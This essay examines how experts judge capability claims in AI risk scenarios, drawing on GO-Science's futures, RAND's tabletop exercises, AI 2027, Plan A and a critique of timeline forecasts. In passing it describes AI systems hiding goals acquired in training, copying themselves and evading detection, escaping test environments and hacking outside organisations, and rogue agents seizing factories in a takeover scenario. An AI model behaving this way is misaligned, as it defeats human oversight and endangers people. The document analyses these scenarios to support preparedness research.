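# How experts judge the plausibility of specific capabilities in AI risk scenarios

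## What does it mean to call an AI capability plausible?

An AI risk scenario is a written account, usually with dates, of how advances in artificial intelligence could lead to serious harm or very rapid social change. Researchers and governments write them to work out what to prepare for. In a takeover scenario, AI systems gain lasting control over people and institutions. In a transition scenario, AI remakes the economy or the balance of power within a few years, with or without a takeover.

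A capability claim is a statement that an AI system can do a specified thing, to a specified standard, by a certain time or under certain conditions. "By 2028 an AI system will break into a hospital's network without human help" is a loose capability claim, because it doesn't specify how well the hospital defends itself or how often the system succeeds. "AI will become dangerous" is not a capability claim, because it doesn't specify what the system can do.

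A scenario's plot usually depends on a few capability claims, even when much of the scenario concerns matters such as elections, rivalries and boardroom decisions. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the British government's science office, GO-Science, describes five contrasting futures. In Take-Off, leading systems outperform human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029, hide goals they picked up in training, and hold significant control over critical systems. In Slow Burn, AI speeds up AI research without fully automating it, and robots manage only repetitive work in controlled places such as factories. Governments compete over AI in both futures, but only Take-Off has machines that could plausibly defeat those governments.

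### The claims that scenarios lean on

Automated AI research is usually the most important capability in a scenario, because it determines when the others arrive. If AI systems do most of the work of improving AI, each generation can help produce the next one sooner. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines two milestones that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses to track this. A company has a "Superhuman AI Researcher" roughly when it would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on automated ones than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. A scenario that reaches the researcher milestone early can compress decades of later progress into a few years. If it doesn't reach that milestone early, its author needs another reason for such rapid progress.

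Cyber offence would let an AI system, or a person using one, steal money and computing power or disable an opponent. Help with biological weapons would let people who now lack the skill cause mass harm. The usual claim about this capability concerns uplift, which is how much access to an AI system improves a person's success at a task compared with working without it. Mass persuasion would let a system recruit human allies or swing political decisions. Fast robot production tends to appear late in these scenarios, because software that has displaced people still needs robots to run power stations and repair machinery. The claim that robots could be produced this fast is as much about factories and materials as about AI.

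Some of these capabilities could arrive well before artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches people across most kinds of work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of the field from the research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), warns that less general systems might still pose significant risks in cybersecurity, biological research and persuasion. So an expert who doubts that AGI is near has not given an opinion on capabilities in those three areas.

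### Possible, plausible, probable

*Strong & Weak Methods* (2013), a paper on the logic of uncertainty, distinguishes three words that people conflate in ordinary speech. A statement is possible if it violates no necessary condition. It is plausible if it is possible and an argument supports it. It is probable if there is evidence in its favour and no incompatible alternative is more probable. A claim about a capability is plausible if someone can give a coherent, credible description of how the capability would come about, with no absurd steps.

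Scenario writers also judge the plausibility of whole stories. *Polyscene* (2026), a paper on generating scenarios by computer, treats a story as plausible when its actors can carry out each action and each action makes sense at that point, meaning it serves the actor's goals and connects causally to the rest of the story. In the paper's example, a cartel may be able to impose an embargo, but that ability does not explain why it would. Capability claims concern whether an action can happen at all. An AI system that could seize a power grid still needs a reason to do it, and experts on AI capabilities may have little to offer on whether it would have one.

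A panel can call a claim plausible and give it a 2% chance without contradicting itself. Suppose the claim is that AI systems will run a robot industry without human workers by 2035, and that getting there takes five steps. The panel finds each step believable and gives each a 46% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all five is 0.46 to the fifth power, or about 2%. The result is low because so many steps must all happen, and a reader who takes "plausible" to mean "likely" will misread the panel. Similarly, adding a step can make a story easier to believe, but it can never make the whole story more likely.

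People have long disagreed about whether scenarios should carry probabilities at all. *The Scenario Culture* (2019) gives the case against. A handful of scenarios rarely covers every outcome, their elements depend on one another in ways that quickly make the arithmetic unreliable, and the people using them may have some control over what happens. The pathways that the UN's climate panel uses for future greenhouse gas concentrations come without probabilities, and GO-Science likewise treats the likelihood of its AI futures as out of scope. But the same paper points out that omitting probabilities also has a drawback, since calling every scenario equally plausible arguably endorses the view that none is more likely than another.

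Sarma and colleagues favour planning without agreed probabilities. They observe that defence planners prepare for contingencies that are plausible and consequential and that require preparation, without waiting for consensus on how likely they are. That is a good reason to take a 2% chance of catastrophe seriously. Probability estimates are still useful, because a ministry with a limited budget has to choose which plausible catastrophes to prepare for.

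Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also uses the word in its safety policy, which has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and when that speed is "plausibly attributable" to AI automating research. On the definitions above, the second condition requires a good argument that AI is the cause, but not better-than-even odds. The evaluation organisation METR used the word in a similar way in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning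 threshold.

### A capability exists, spreads, and changes society

Two people can accept the same definition of a capability and still have different events in mind. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages. "Capability existence" is when any AI system first has the capability, probably inside the company that built it. "Operational deployment" is when widely used products or workflows include it. "Societal transformation onset" is when it measurably affects productivity, jobs, national security or geopolitics on a significant scale.

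They give the example of a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045. Both forecasts could be right, even though they seem to conflict. A laboratory could build the system in 2030, firms could spend the next eight years sorting out liability, cost and retraining, and the effect could show up in employment statistics in 2046. To find out whether the two disagree, someone would have to ask the economist when the system will first exist and the computer scientist when it will have a major effect on labour.

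How long the gaps last is uncertain. Sarma and colleagues report that American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into gains across the whole sector, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. They add that capable AI systems might help speed their own deployment. GO-Science raises the opposite possibility, that adoption stays low despite high capability because access is scarce or because law and custom limit use.

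Risk scenarios require a capability to reach different stages of deployment. Mass unemployment requires deployment across an economy, a cyberattack requires one capable system and one user, and automated AI research requires use only by the company that owns the system. Expecting slow adoption is therefore a strong reason to doubt mass unemployment, but a much weaker reason to doubt a takeover that begins inside a laboratory.

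### Turning a slogan into a claim that someone can judge

Whether the claim "AI takes over programming at a leading company" had come true by the middle of 2026 depends on what "takes over" means. If it means writing most of the code, it was already true at Anthropic, where Claude was writing more than 80% of the new production code merged, according to *80% Code Used In Claude Is Written By Claude, Claims Anthopic* (Ghosh, 2026). It was clearly false if it means leading most of the work or doing it without humans. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the company's own index of research automation had Claude "leading" about 26% of its AI research and development in August, and fully autonomous in none of the work measured. Experts could have disagreed about the claim while each citing a correct figure from the same company that summer.

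The first step in making a capability claim clear is to specify the task. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) carefully define a "superhuman coder" to support *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI automates its own development. Their definition includes the coding involved in AI research, such as implementing an experiment, but excludes choosing which experiments to run. That exclusion is large, because a company could have a superhuman coder and still depend on people for every research decision.

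The definition of the superhuman coder also specifies how well it must perform and how much computing it may use. It has to handle any coding task that the company's best engineer can do. Using 5% of its computing budget, the company must be able to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, and each agent must finish tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer. A company with 200 research engineers would need to run 6,000 agents that together do the work of 180,000 copies of its best engineer. An AI system that only matched a good engineer at the same price would fit most people's idea of "taking over programming" but fall short of this definition by a factor of hundreds.

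A forecast date must refer to a specific event. Lifland and Jurkovic forecast when the leading company will develop the system internally, which may be months before the public sees it. They also assume no large catastrophe, no government or self-imposed slowdown, and no significant disruption to supply chains. Without such conditions, a forecaster who expects regulation and one who expects technical failure might give the same low probability for different reasons.

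Slogans about AI capabilities leave out human help more often than any other element. Google's chief executive said that AI generates 75% of the company's new code, but *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that this code is subject to engineers' approval. The intermediate milestones in *Timelines Forecast* show how to specify the amount of help. In an early milestone, the system gets clear instructions and automatic tests that check whether its code works, and it changes at most 10,000 lines. A later one involves a codebase of up to 500,000 lines. After that, the system has no tests and only a vague description of what the project should deliver.

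Finding evidence for a capability is harder than it looks. The AI Futures Project now prefers a milestone called the Automated Coder, which a company reaches when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This test is easy to understand and reflects AI's practical value. However, no company is likely to face that choice, so judges have to infer what a company would choose. One proxy is an AI system's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. But Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They favour estimates of how much AI speeds up a company's engineers.

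Companies hold most of that information. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic built its automation index from about 15,000 tasks sampled from internal records. Claude studied how people and AI did the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings. Giving outsiders access only partly solves the problem. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was accelerating Anthropic's research, using internal performance data, staffing figures, surveys and about 15 interviews. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. A claim that only confidential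 data can settle will stay in dispute unless its author names in advance who will see the data and what they will publish.

With all of this fixed, the slogan might become:

> By 31 December 2027, an AI system inside Anthropic, Google or OpenAI will complete at least 80% of a random sample of coding tasks from that company's AI research. Each task would take one of the company's engineers about a month. The system will receive a one-page description of each task and no tests, corrections or advice. It will cost no more than the engineer, and senior engineers who do not know who wrote the code will rate it as good as their best colleague's. An outside assessor with access to the company's records will publish the result by 31 March 2028.

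Two people who assign this claim probabilities of 20% and 70% are disagreeing about the same thing. The wording still needs a rule for the case in which every company refuses the assessor, since a refusal is little evidence about the capability. The claim is also much weaker than the superhuman coder, because it requires only one engineer's output at one engineer's price. A high probability for it therefore doesn't justify a high probability for a scenario that requires thousands of fast, cheap agents.

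### Who does the judging

Domain experts are specialists in the subject of the question, such as virologists or AI researchers. They know which steps are hard and which published results do not work in practice, and some have seen unreleased systems. But their knowledge is narrow, and scenario claims often go beyond it. A virologist can say where a novice would fail in the laboratory but may never have tested what a current model would tell that novice. An AI researcher may have tested the model but not know where the novice would fail. Knowing a field also does not necessarily make someone good at forecasting it. Sarma and colleagues note that experts necessarily lack a track record on predicting AGI, and that surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about their field.

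Superforecasters are generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on questions, mostly geopolitical, that resolve within months or a few years. They should know how often things of a given kind happen, how to combine small pieces of evidence, and how sure to be. They need a well-specified question, and they depend on others for the technical facts. Their record offers less assurance about their forecasts of an unprecedented event decades away.

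Scenario authors know their causal chain better than anyone, including which assumption they were least sure of and what else fails if it is wrong. But they also chose the story, and after months of making it coherent, they can come to feel that it is likely. Some therefore bring in other judges early. Lifland and Jurkovic, for example, published estimates from three professional forecasters next to their own.

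Outside critics of a finished scenario have no duty to make it work. They check its definitions and arithmetic and look for missing steps, as *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast* does when it judges the superhuman-coder forecast by the forecast's own definition. Critics can show that an argument fails without knowing whether its conclusion is false, and they seldom have access to the company data that might settle that question.

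## How do scenario workshops and tabletop exercises test a capability claim?

Once a capability claim is specific enough to judge, its author can check whether it fits the rest of the scenario. In a scenario workshop, experts compare the claim with assumptions about business, politics and safety. In a tabletop exercise, participants play the officials, companies or AI systems involved and respond as events unfold. These methods are good at finding contradictions and missing steps, but they do not measure how likely the capability is.

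### Finding futures that hold together

In 2023 GO-Science built its first AI scenarios by combining expert workshops with general morphological analysis, a technique for listing the states that several variables could take and working out which can occur together. The team first chose five "critical uncertainties", factors that are very important to AI's future and hard to predict. These were AI's capability, who owns it and can access it, its safety, how widely people use it, and geopolitics. The team then drew an axis for each, running between two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030.

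Five axes with two outcomes each give 32 combinations. The team tested each outcome against every other and threw out the combinations that were implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative, and the team wrote a full narrative for each.

Comparing outcomes in pairs is efficient because ruling out one pair eliminates many futures. If experts decide that very capable AI cannot coexist with low use, they remove eight of the 32 combinations, whatever happens on the other three axes. The approach helps even more when the axes have more positions. Six axes with five positions each produce 15,625 combinations but only 375 pairs, which a group of experts could work through.

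A wrong judgment about one pair also eliminates eight futures, and experts could easily disagree about the pair in this example. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), which reports on the 2023 work, includes a future that scores 5 out of 5 for capability but only 2 for use. The 2026 scenarios instead generally assume that higher capability leads to higher adoption.

Testing outcomes in pairs can also miss a conflict among three of them. AI progress could stay rapid despite a disrupted chip supply if one company had a large stockpile. Many companies could compete despite the disruption if progress were slow, and they could compete during rapid progress if chips were plentiful. But if progress is rapid, many companies are competing and the chip supply is disrupted, it is hard to see where the companies get their chips.

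The five futures chosen in 2023 received these scores:

| Axis | Unpredictable Advanced AI | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | AI Disrupts the Workforce | AI "Wild West" | AI Disappoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Access | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Safety | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Use | 2 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Global cooperation | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Two of the five scenarios have the highest capability score, but that 40% share is not an estimate of how likely such AI is, because the experts voted for variety and the team deliberately left out largely benign futures. The team consulted more than 70 experts, but it worked quickly to be ready for the UK's AI Safety Summit that November and warned that it might have missed some evidence or perspectives.

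The June 2026 update keeps the method but has six uncertainties. In response to peer review, GO-Science separated labour displacement from adoption, because how widely firms use AI differs from how many workers it replaces. It moved constraints on AI development from the ownership axis to the capability axis and rewrote the evidence for every axis. It also added a more positive scenario, Augmented Growth, in which AI can do most of what a remote worker does, but people stay involved in most tasks and many new jobs appear.

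Each axis runs from 1 to 5. At 1 on the capability axis, AI automates many digital tasks but struggles with longer, open-ended ones and is not fully reliable. It supports scientific discoveries but cannot drive breakthroughs by itself or keep learning once in use. At 5, it outperforms experts in nearly all cognitive abilities, learns from its mistakes, produces breakthrough insights, and coordinates with people and other AI systems. GO-Science considers this range plausible for 2030, so even AI at 1 is substantially more capable than AI was in June 2026.

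The low end, in which AI still cannot drive breakthroughs by itself in 2030, may already be too low. In early August 2026, the host of a podcast from the legal-affairs site Lawfare remarked that AI seemed to be solving the hardest mathematics problems in quick succession.

GO-Science doesn't give likelihoods for its scenarios because, it argues, calculating probabilities cannot resolve the uncertainty when even the range of possible outcomes is unknown. It says policymakers do better to test their plans against several futures. Probabilities would also be hard to interpret because the scenarios overlap, so 2030 could contain parts of several, and because they leave out any new intervention by the UK government. The team behind the 2023 set called it implausible that the government would do nothing.

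A simpler design relies less on elimination and more on review. CFG's *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, from a European think tank, uses only two variables: whether automated research makes AI improve fast or gradually, and whether one actor or several control its development. The team used these to write five scenarios with two endings each. CFG then asked independent AI experts to criticise the drafts in structured sessions. Reviewers can notice a conflict among three or four assumptions that a comparison of pairs would miss, but they see only the futures the writers chose to develop.

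### Giving the claim to players

People who have to act on a claim soon discover what they would need to know about it. RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises use a format that began in studies of nuclear proliferation and related problems, according to RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*. Girven, one of the researchers involved, counted 52 runs of nine AI scenarios in about a year, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* page now puts the total in the hundreds.

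A session lasts two hours, and the 10 to 16 participants need no preparation. They often play the US president's senior national security advisers. An expert briefs them on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, and they discuss what to recommend. Then the crisis changes, usually for the worse. Notetakers record which questions the advice depended on and which capabilities and plans the players wished they had.

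A report in RAND's *Infinite Potential* series (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. Players first learn that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, they learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking control of factories.

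RAND told the players that the attack had happened, so they did not judge whether AI agents could carry it out. The exercise can test whether AI agents, if they could launch such an attack, would get as far as the scenario requires. That depends partly on the people trying to stop them, and the players struggled. They wanted to mobilise against China in places such as the Taiwan Strait if it was behind the attack, but they wanted its help to lock down networks if a rogue AI was responsible. They could not do both, so they needed to identify the attacker quickly, and they had no reliable way to do it.

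In every run, players also questioned whether the US government could shut down vulnerable machines on a large scale. In one run, they realised the AI had probably compromised the telecommunications they were relying on to coordinate a response. A scenario in which a government contains such an attack within days would need to explain how it shuts down the machines and how it coordinates if its telecommunications are compromised.

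These results are weaker evidence that the AI would win, because the set-up favours it. RAND told players to assume that computer systems would be about as vulnerable as they were in 2025, even though AI had become far better at attacking them. In reality, defenders might use similar AI to fix the weaknesses first. The AI and China followed a script instead of being played by participants. The 50 participants, 33 analysts and 17 current or former officials, were well suited to judging how a government would respond, but not necessarily what an AI agent could do to a water system. Smith and colleagues plan runs in which players can trace an attack quickly or have better-protected infrastructure. Comparing these with the original runs would show how much the outcome depends on each assumption.

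In another scenario, Two Moonshots, the capability claim itself is in doubt. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs. Players hear from US intelligence agencies that China has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announces that it has crossed a threshold it considers AGI, and asks for government support.

The players' advice depended on how much time they thought they had to respond, which depended on how they defined AGI. Those who thought AGI would give the first country to build it an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. The players most concerned about safety would give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China. People with the same briefing therefore gave conflicting advice, partly because the term "AGI" did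 not specify what the system could do or how long a rival would need to catch up. If governments in a scenario start racing when AGI arrives, the author should specify both.

*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. Players' advice depended partly on whether they considered AI a "force multiplier" for biological threats or a "game changer", but neither phrase specifies how much AI adds to the threat.

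Governments may also be unable to tell whether a capability exists. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials acting as a cabinet. In the exercise, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model with government backing, to carry out cyberattacks at scale. The officials had no trustworthy way to assess the model themselves and had to rely on its developer. Without agreed thresholds, they spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis instead of responding to one. Then an equally capable model appeared that anyone could download, and the officials lost the leverage they had over a single developer. A scenario in which governments act as soon as AI becomes dangerous therefore has to explain how they would learn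 that it had.

### Asking what happens next

The AI Futures Project drew on about 25 tabletop exercises for *AI 2027*. The group's later *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposes a related test that a single writer can apply. Anyone with a policy proposal writes a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better. The writer keeps asking what happens next, and also asks whether the world is "in equilibrium", meaning that every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given what the others are doing and the limits it faces.

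Asking what happens next can reveal a capability claim that nobody had stated. Suppose a government plans to retrain office workers whose jobs AI has taken. The workers move into manual trades, and the AI systems that replaced them work on robotics. The plan succeeds only if robots stay worse than people at those trades for long enough to make the retraining worthwhile. A robotics expert can judge that claim, but could say little about a general promise to help displaced workers.

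The method also exposed a gap in the group's plan. Its writers wanted the United States and China to agree to pause AI development before either had a superhuman coder. But each country would have a strong incentive to cheat, and much of the technology for checking compliance did not exist. The writers added a crash programme to develop it, "Operation Warp Speed for Verification", earlier in the story. They also changed their present-day policy priorities.

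A reader of the post objected that the equilibrium test fails for leaders who act on ego or whim, citing recent American tariffs and export controls. The group does allow actors to behave against their interests, through ignorance or a failure to coordinate, as long as the writer states the reason. This is a sensible rule for catching convenient accidents, but it could also lead writers to leave out the kind of erratic decision the reader described.

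### Applying the method to Plan A

The AI Futures Project released the finished scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026 and described it in the announcement as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than the best humans at everything and also faster and cheaper, from 2030 to 2040. Co-author Thomas Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim is to spread development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

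The writers applied the equilibrium test to every country except the United States. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who contributed to the scenario, explains that they assumed America makes only good choices, while other countries follow their incentives and try to thwart it when that serves them. In the scenario, China accepts the deal partly because it is losing the race, so an enforced tie would be an improvement.

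The terms of the deal then follow from asking what would happen next. Since neither country trusts the other, they take joint control of the supply of new chips, track down existing ones, and put them in data centres that both can inspect. The monitoring technology would be ready in one to two years. The scenario estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, so it supposes that China hides the remaining 1.5% and uses them to train a military AI. By its calculation, this AI would need more than a decade to reach runaway self-improvement, so the deal has to achieve its purpose within about that time.

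They also considered what would happen if the deal collapsed after both countries had built many more data centres. In the Lawfare interview, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, guessed that ten times as much computing power would make AI research about three times as fast, and a hundred times as much would make it about ten times as fast. At ten times the speed, a final year of research would take about five weeks. The plan therefore puts kill switches in the new data centres. As a cruder safeguard, America could build its data centres in Mongolia and China could build its in Canada. If war came, each would destroy its own chips before the other could seize them.

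Each repair makes the story more consistent but adds a technical claim that could be wrong. If inspectors found only 90% of existing chips, the hidden project would have nearly seven times as many as the writers assume. By Kokotajlo's rule of thumb, its research would go about two and a half times as fast, and a decade of safety would shrink to about four years. Experts on chip supply could therefore help as much in judging Plan A as experts on AI.

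Outside readers soon found other weak points. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that researchers might publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, which would make control of large data centres much less useful. A co-author of the scenario replied that restricting the exchange of ideas would have some benefits, but would probably make it harder for the public to assess AI's risks. Another reader asked why the American government in the story never takes over the AI companies, despite strong political motives to do so. Kokotajlo himself regrets that almost no serious domestic regulation happens before the deal with China, because he now thinks such regulation would make the deal easier to reach.

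Kokotajlo considers war games a stricter test than scenario scrutiny because one participant's job is to break the plan. His example is a Japanese war game held before the Battle of Midway in 1942, in which the officer playing the Americans had a fleet waiting to the north and wrecked the Japanese force. The planners dismissed the result because they believed the Americans did not know the Japanese were coming. The Americans did know, and Japan lost the battle. The war game had correctly shown that the plan depended on surprise, but not how likely the Americans were to know about the attack.

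### Why a detailed story can seem too likely

A plan that fails scenario scrutiny probably has a serious flaw, but one that passes may still be unlikely to work. The AI Futures Project compares a scenario to the blueprint a builder submits with a bid, which a client should insist on seeing but should not treat as enough reason to award the contract. Similarly, GO-Science's rejection of 19 of 32 combinations shows which futures deserve almost no probability, but not how to divide the probability among the rest.

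Kokotajlo also estimates how likely governments are to adopt Plan A, which is a political judgment separate from whether the plan is coherent. In July 2026, AI systems broke out of their test environments and hacked outside organisations. After the incident involving OpenAI, he raised his estimate from 15% to 18%, according to Lawfare, though the incident had not made the plan more coherent.

Writing a detailed scenario can also distort such estimates, because people tend to judge an event more likely when they can easily imagine it. Psychologists call this the "simulation heuristic". An author who has spent a year on one future can picture it far more easily than other futures. Readers may be biased in the same way, especially since a scenario rarely shows which events its author is sure of and which are guesses.

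The AI Futures Project accepts that this can happen and that writers may become more confident while still confused about parts of the story they glossed over. It replies that abstract arguments leave writers even more confused, and that outside reviewers can find the confusion that remains. To avoid fixing on one future, it favours policies that would work in many and wants to write scenarios with different starting conditions and turning points. It has begun to do so. Kokotajlo says the group deliberately gave Plan A a later default date for superintelligence than *AI 2027* because it is uncertain about the timing.

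This is a good answer to the charge of confusion, since a reviewer can point to a missing step. It is a less convincing answer to the simulation heuristic, because reviewers read the same vivid story as everyone else. A second scenario makes a second future easy to imagine without showing how likely either is. As a precaution, reviewers could estimate the probability of the main capability claims before and after reading the scenario. If their estimates rise and they cannot name any new evidence or argument that persuaded them, the storytelling is probably responsible.

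## What did critics find when they tested AI 2027?

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025 and offered prizes for the best alternative scenarios. This began an unusually public case of scenario red-teaming, a deliberate attempt to find a scenario's weakest assumptions. *AI 2027* contains many dates and numbers, so critics could check its arithmetic immediately, and by late 2026 anyone could compare its early predictions with events.

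The writers had worked through the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and did it again. Besides the 25 or so tabletop exercises, they drew on feedback from more than 100 people, including dozens of experts in AI governance and technical work. They considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the writers, says they wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, knowing that a vaguer story would be more likely to be true.

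### The claims the plot needs

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its models, which it numbers from Agent-0 upwards. The plot needs these capabilities, in this order:

| Date in the story | Capability claim |
|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Agents handle errands unreliably, while coding agents sometimes save their users days |
| Late 2025 | Agent-1 is very good at helping with AI research, hacks well, and could substantially help terrorists design a bioweapon |
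| Early 2026 | AI makes OpenBrain's progress on algorithms 50% faster |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 triples that progress, and could copy itself onto other servers and evade detection |
| March 2027 | Superhuman coder |
| August 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher, which does for all AI research what the coder does for coding |
| November 2027 | An AI vastly better at AI research than the best human |
| December 2027 | Superintelligence |
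| By 2030 | AI can turn forests and fields into factories and solar farms |

In AI 2027, OpenBrain has a superhuman coder, Agent-3, by March. It runs 200,000 copies, equal to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. This raises its progress on algorithms only from three to four times the pace without AI, because experiments still need computing power and people still choose most of them. The multiplier reaches 50 by September, once AI has learned to choose experiments well. An expert could therefore accept the superhuman coder and still reject everything after it.

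AI 2027's own writers thought the progress they assign to 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

### A curve that reaches infinity

The most detailed attack on the scenario is *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025) by titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist. It examines only the forecast for the superhuman coder, including the code behind it.

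The simpler of the forecast's two methods starts from METR's measurements of time horizons. In early 2025, the best AI systems could complete tasks that take a skilled person 15 minutes, and do so with 80% reliability. Each forecaster guessed what time horizon a superhuman coder would need. Nikola Jurkovic chose 1.5 months and Lifland chose 10 years. Both gave about a 40% probability to the time horizon doubling at a steady rate, and about 40% to a "superexponential" trend in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

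Suppose the first doubling takes 4 months. The second takes 3.6 months, the third 3.24, and so on. The total time for infinitely many doublings is finite:

> 4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + 2.92 + … = 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

After *t* months, the time horizon is the starting value multiplied by (1 − *t*/40)^−6.58. Starting at 15 minutes, it reaches about 470 working years in month 36 and more than four million working years in month 39. At month 40, the formula divides by zero. The forecast's own central figure for the first doubling was 4.5 months, which moves that point to month 45.

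The next table shows how long it takes to get from 15 minutes to each of three requirements, counting a year as 2,000 working hours. It leaves out the speed-up that the forecast adds for AI's help with research.

| Time horizon required | Doublings needed | Steady 4-month doublings | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 10 | 40 months | 26 months |
| 10 years | 16 | 65 months | 33 months |
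| 1,000 years | 23 | 92 months | 36 months |

Jurkovic and Lifland disagreed greatly about what a superhuman coder requires. Their disagreement changes the forecast date by about two years if doublings are steady, but by only seven months if they accelerate. Assuming acceleration therefore makes a question that experts could usefully debate almost irrelevant to the date.

The starting time horizon also has little effect on the model's most likely arrival date for the superhuman coder. When a Reddit user changed it in the code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, making it 60 billion times shorter, the most likely date was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

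The 10% reduction does matter. If each doubling took 5% less time than the last, the limit would be 80 months away, and at 20% it would be 20 months away. Yet the original forecast used exactly 10% in every accelerating simulation.

METR had only 11 data points, too few to show which growth curve was right. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to them, each with three adjustable numbers, and both matched about equally well. By 2030, one curve gave an infinite time horizon and the other gave a time horizon of a few months. titotal accepts that a curve that eventually breaks down can still be a fair approximation for a few years, but anyone using such a curve needs a good reason to prefer it to the alternatives.

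The forecast's reasons were weak. One was that companies now release models sooner after training them. titotal pointed out that this counts against the forecast, because if the delay has shrunk, releases have come closer together than the underlying advances did, which makes progress look faster than it was. A better reason was that long tasks may not differ much in the skills they need, so an AI able to do a one-month project would find a two-month project only slightly harder.

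titotal also found problems beyond the curve. The "exponential" half of the forecast was accelerating too, because the code separately assumed that AI would speed up research. When titotal ran that assumption backwards, it implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, while Jurkovic's own estimate of AI's help was between 3% and 30%. The second, more elaborate method appeared to rest on a curve fitted to scores on a test of research engineering. In fact the simulation used dates that the forecasters had chosen by judgment. And a graph that the team had shared widely as the scenario's prediction did not come from the model at all.

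### What the forecasters gave up and what they kept

Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo replied in the comments on the critique and paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They agreed that the graph misrepresented the model, dropped the argument about release delays, and promised to explain where they had used judgment instead of curve-fitting. But they still considered a superhuman coder by 2027 a serious possibility. A version of the model that Lifland had already updated gave it a 25–40% chance by the end of 2027. Lifland wrote that without the accelerating curve, the chance would be much lower but still above 10%.

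AI 2027 defended the curve mainly with the intuition that going from tasks of 100 years to tasks of 1,000 years seems much easier than going from one day to ten. titotal replied that, on the central settings, AI would go from thousand-year tasks to ten-thousand-year tasks in about five weeks of ordinary research. Computing power, data and staff would barely change in that time, so it is unclear what would cause the improvement. The intuition gives a reason to expect some acceleration at very long time horizons, but not the rate of acceleration, which the predicted date depends on.

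The two sides also disagreed about how to build a model. titotal wanted each part to have strong evidence or theory behind it, and thought a simple model was better than a complicated one fitted to little data. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to include every factor they thought important, guessing where they had no data. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomes titotal's work but argues that titotal sometimes demands too close a match with the past. That objection is fair for a forecast about unprecedented machines, but less helpful to readers who took the graphs for extrapolations. When one reader complained that the authors had tuned the numbers to fit their beliefs, Lifland said he had tried not to but probably had to some extent.

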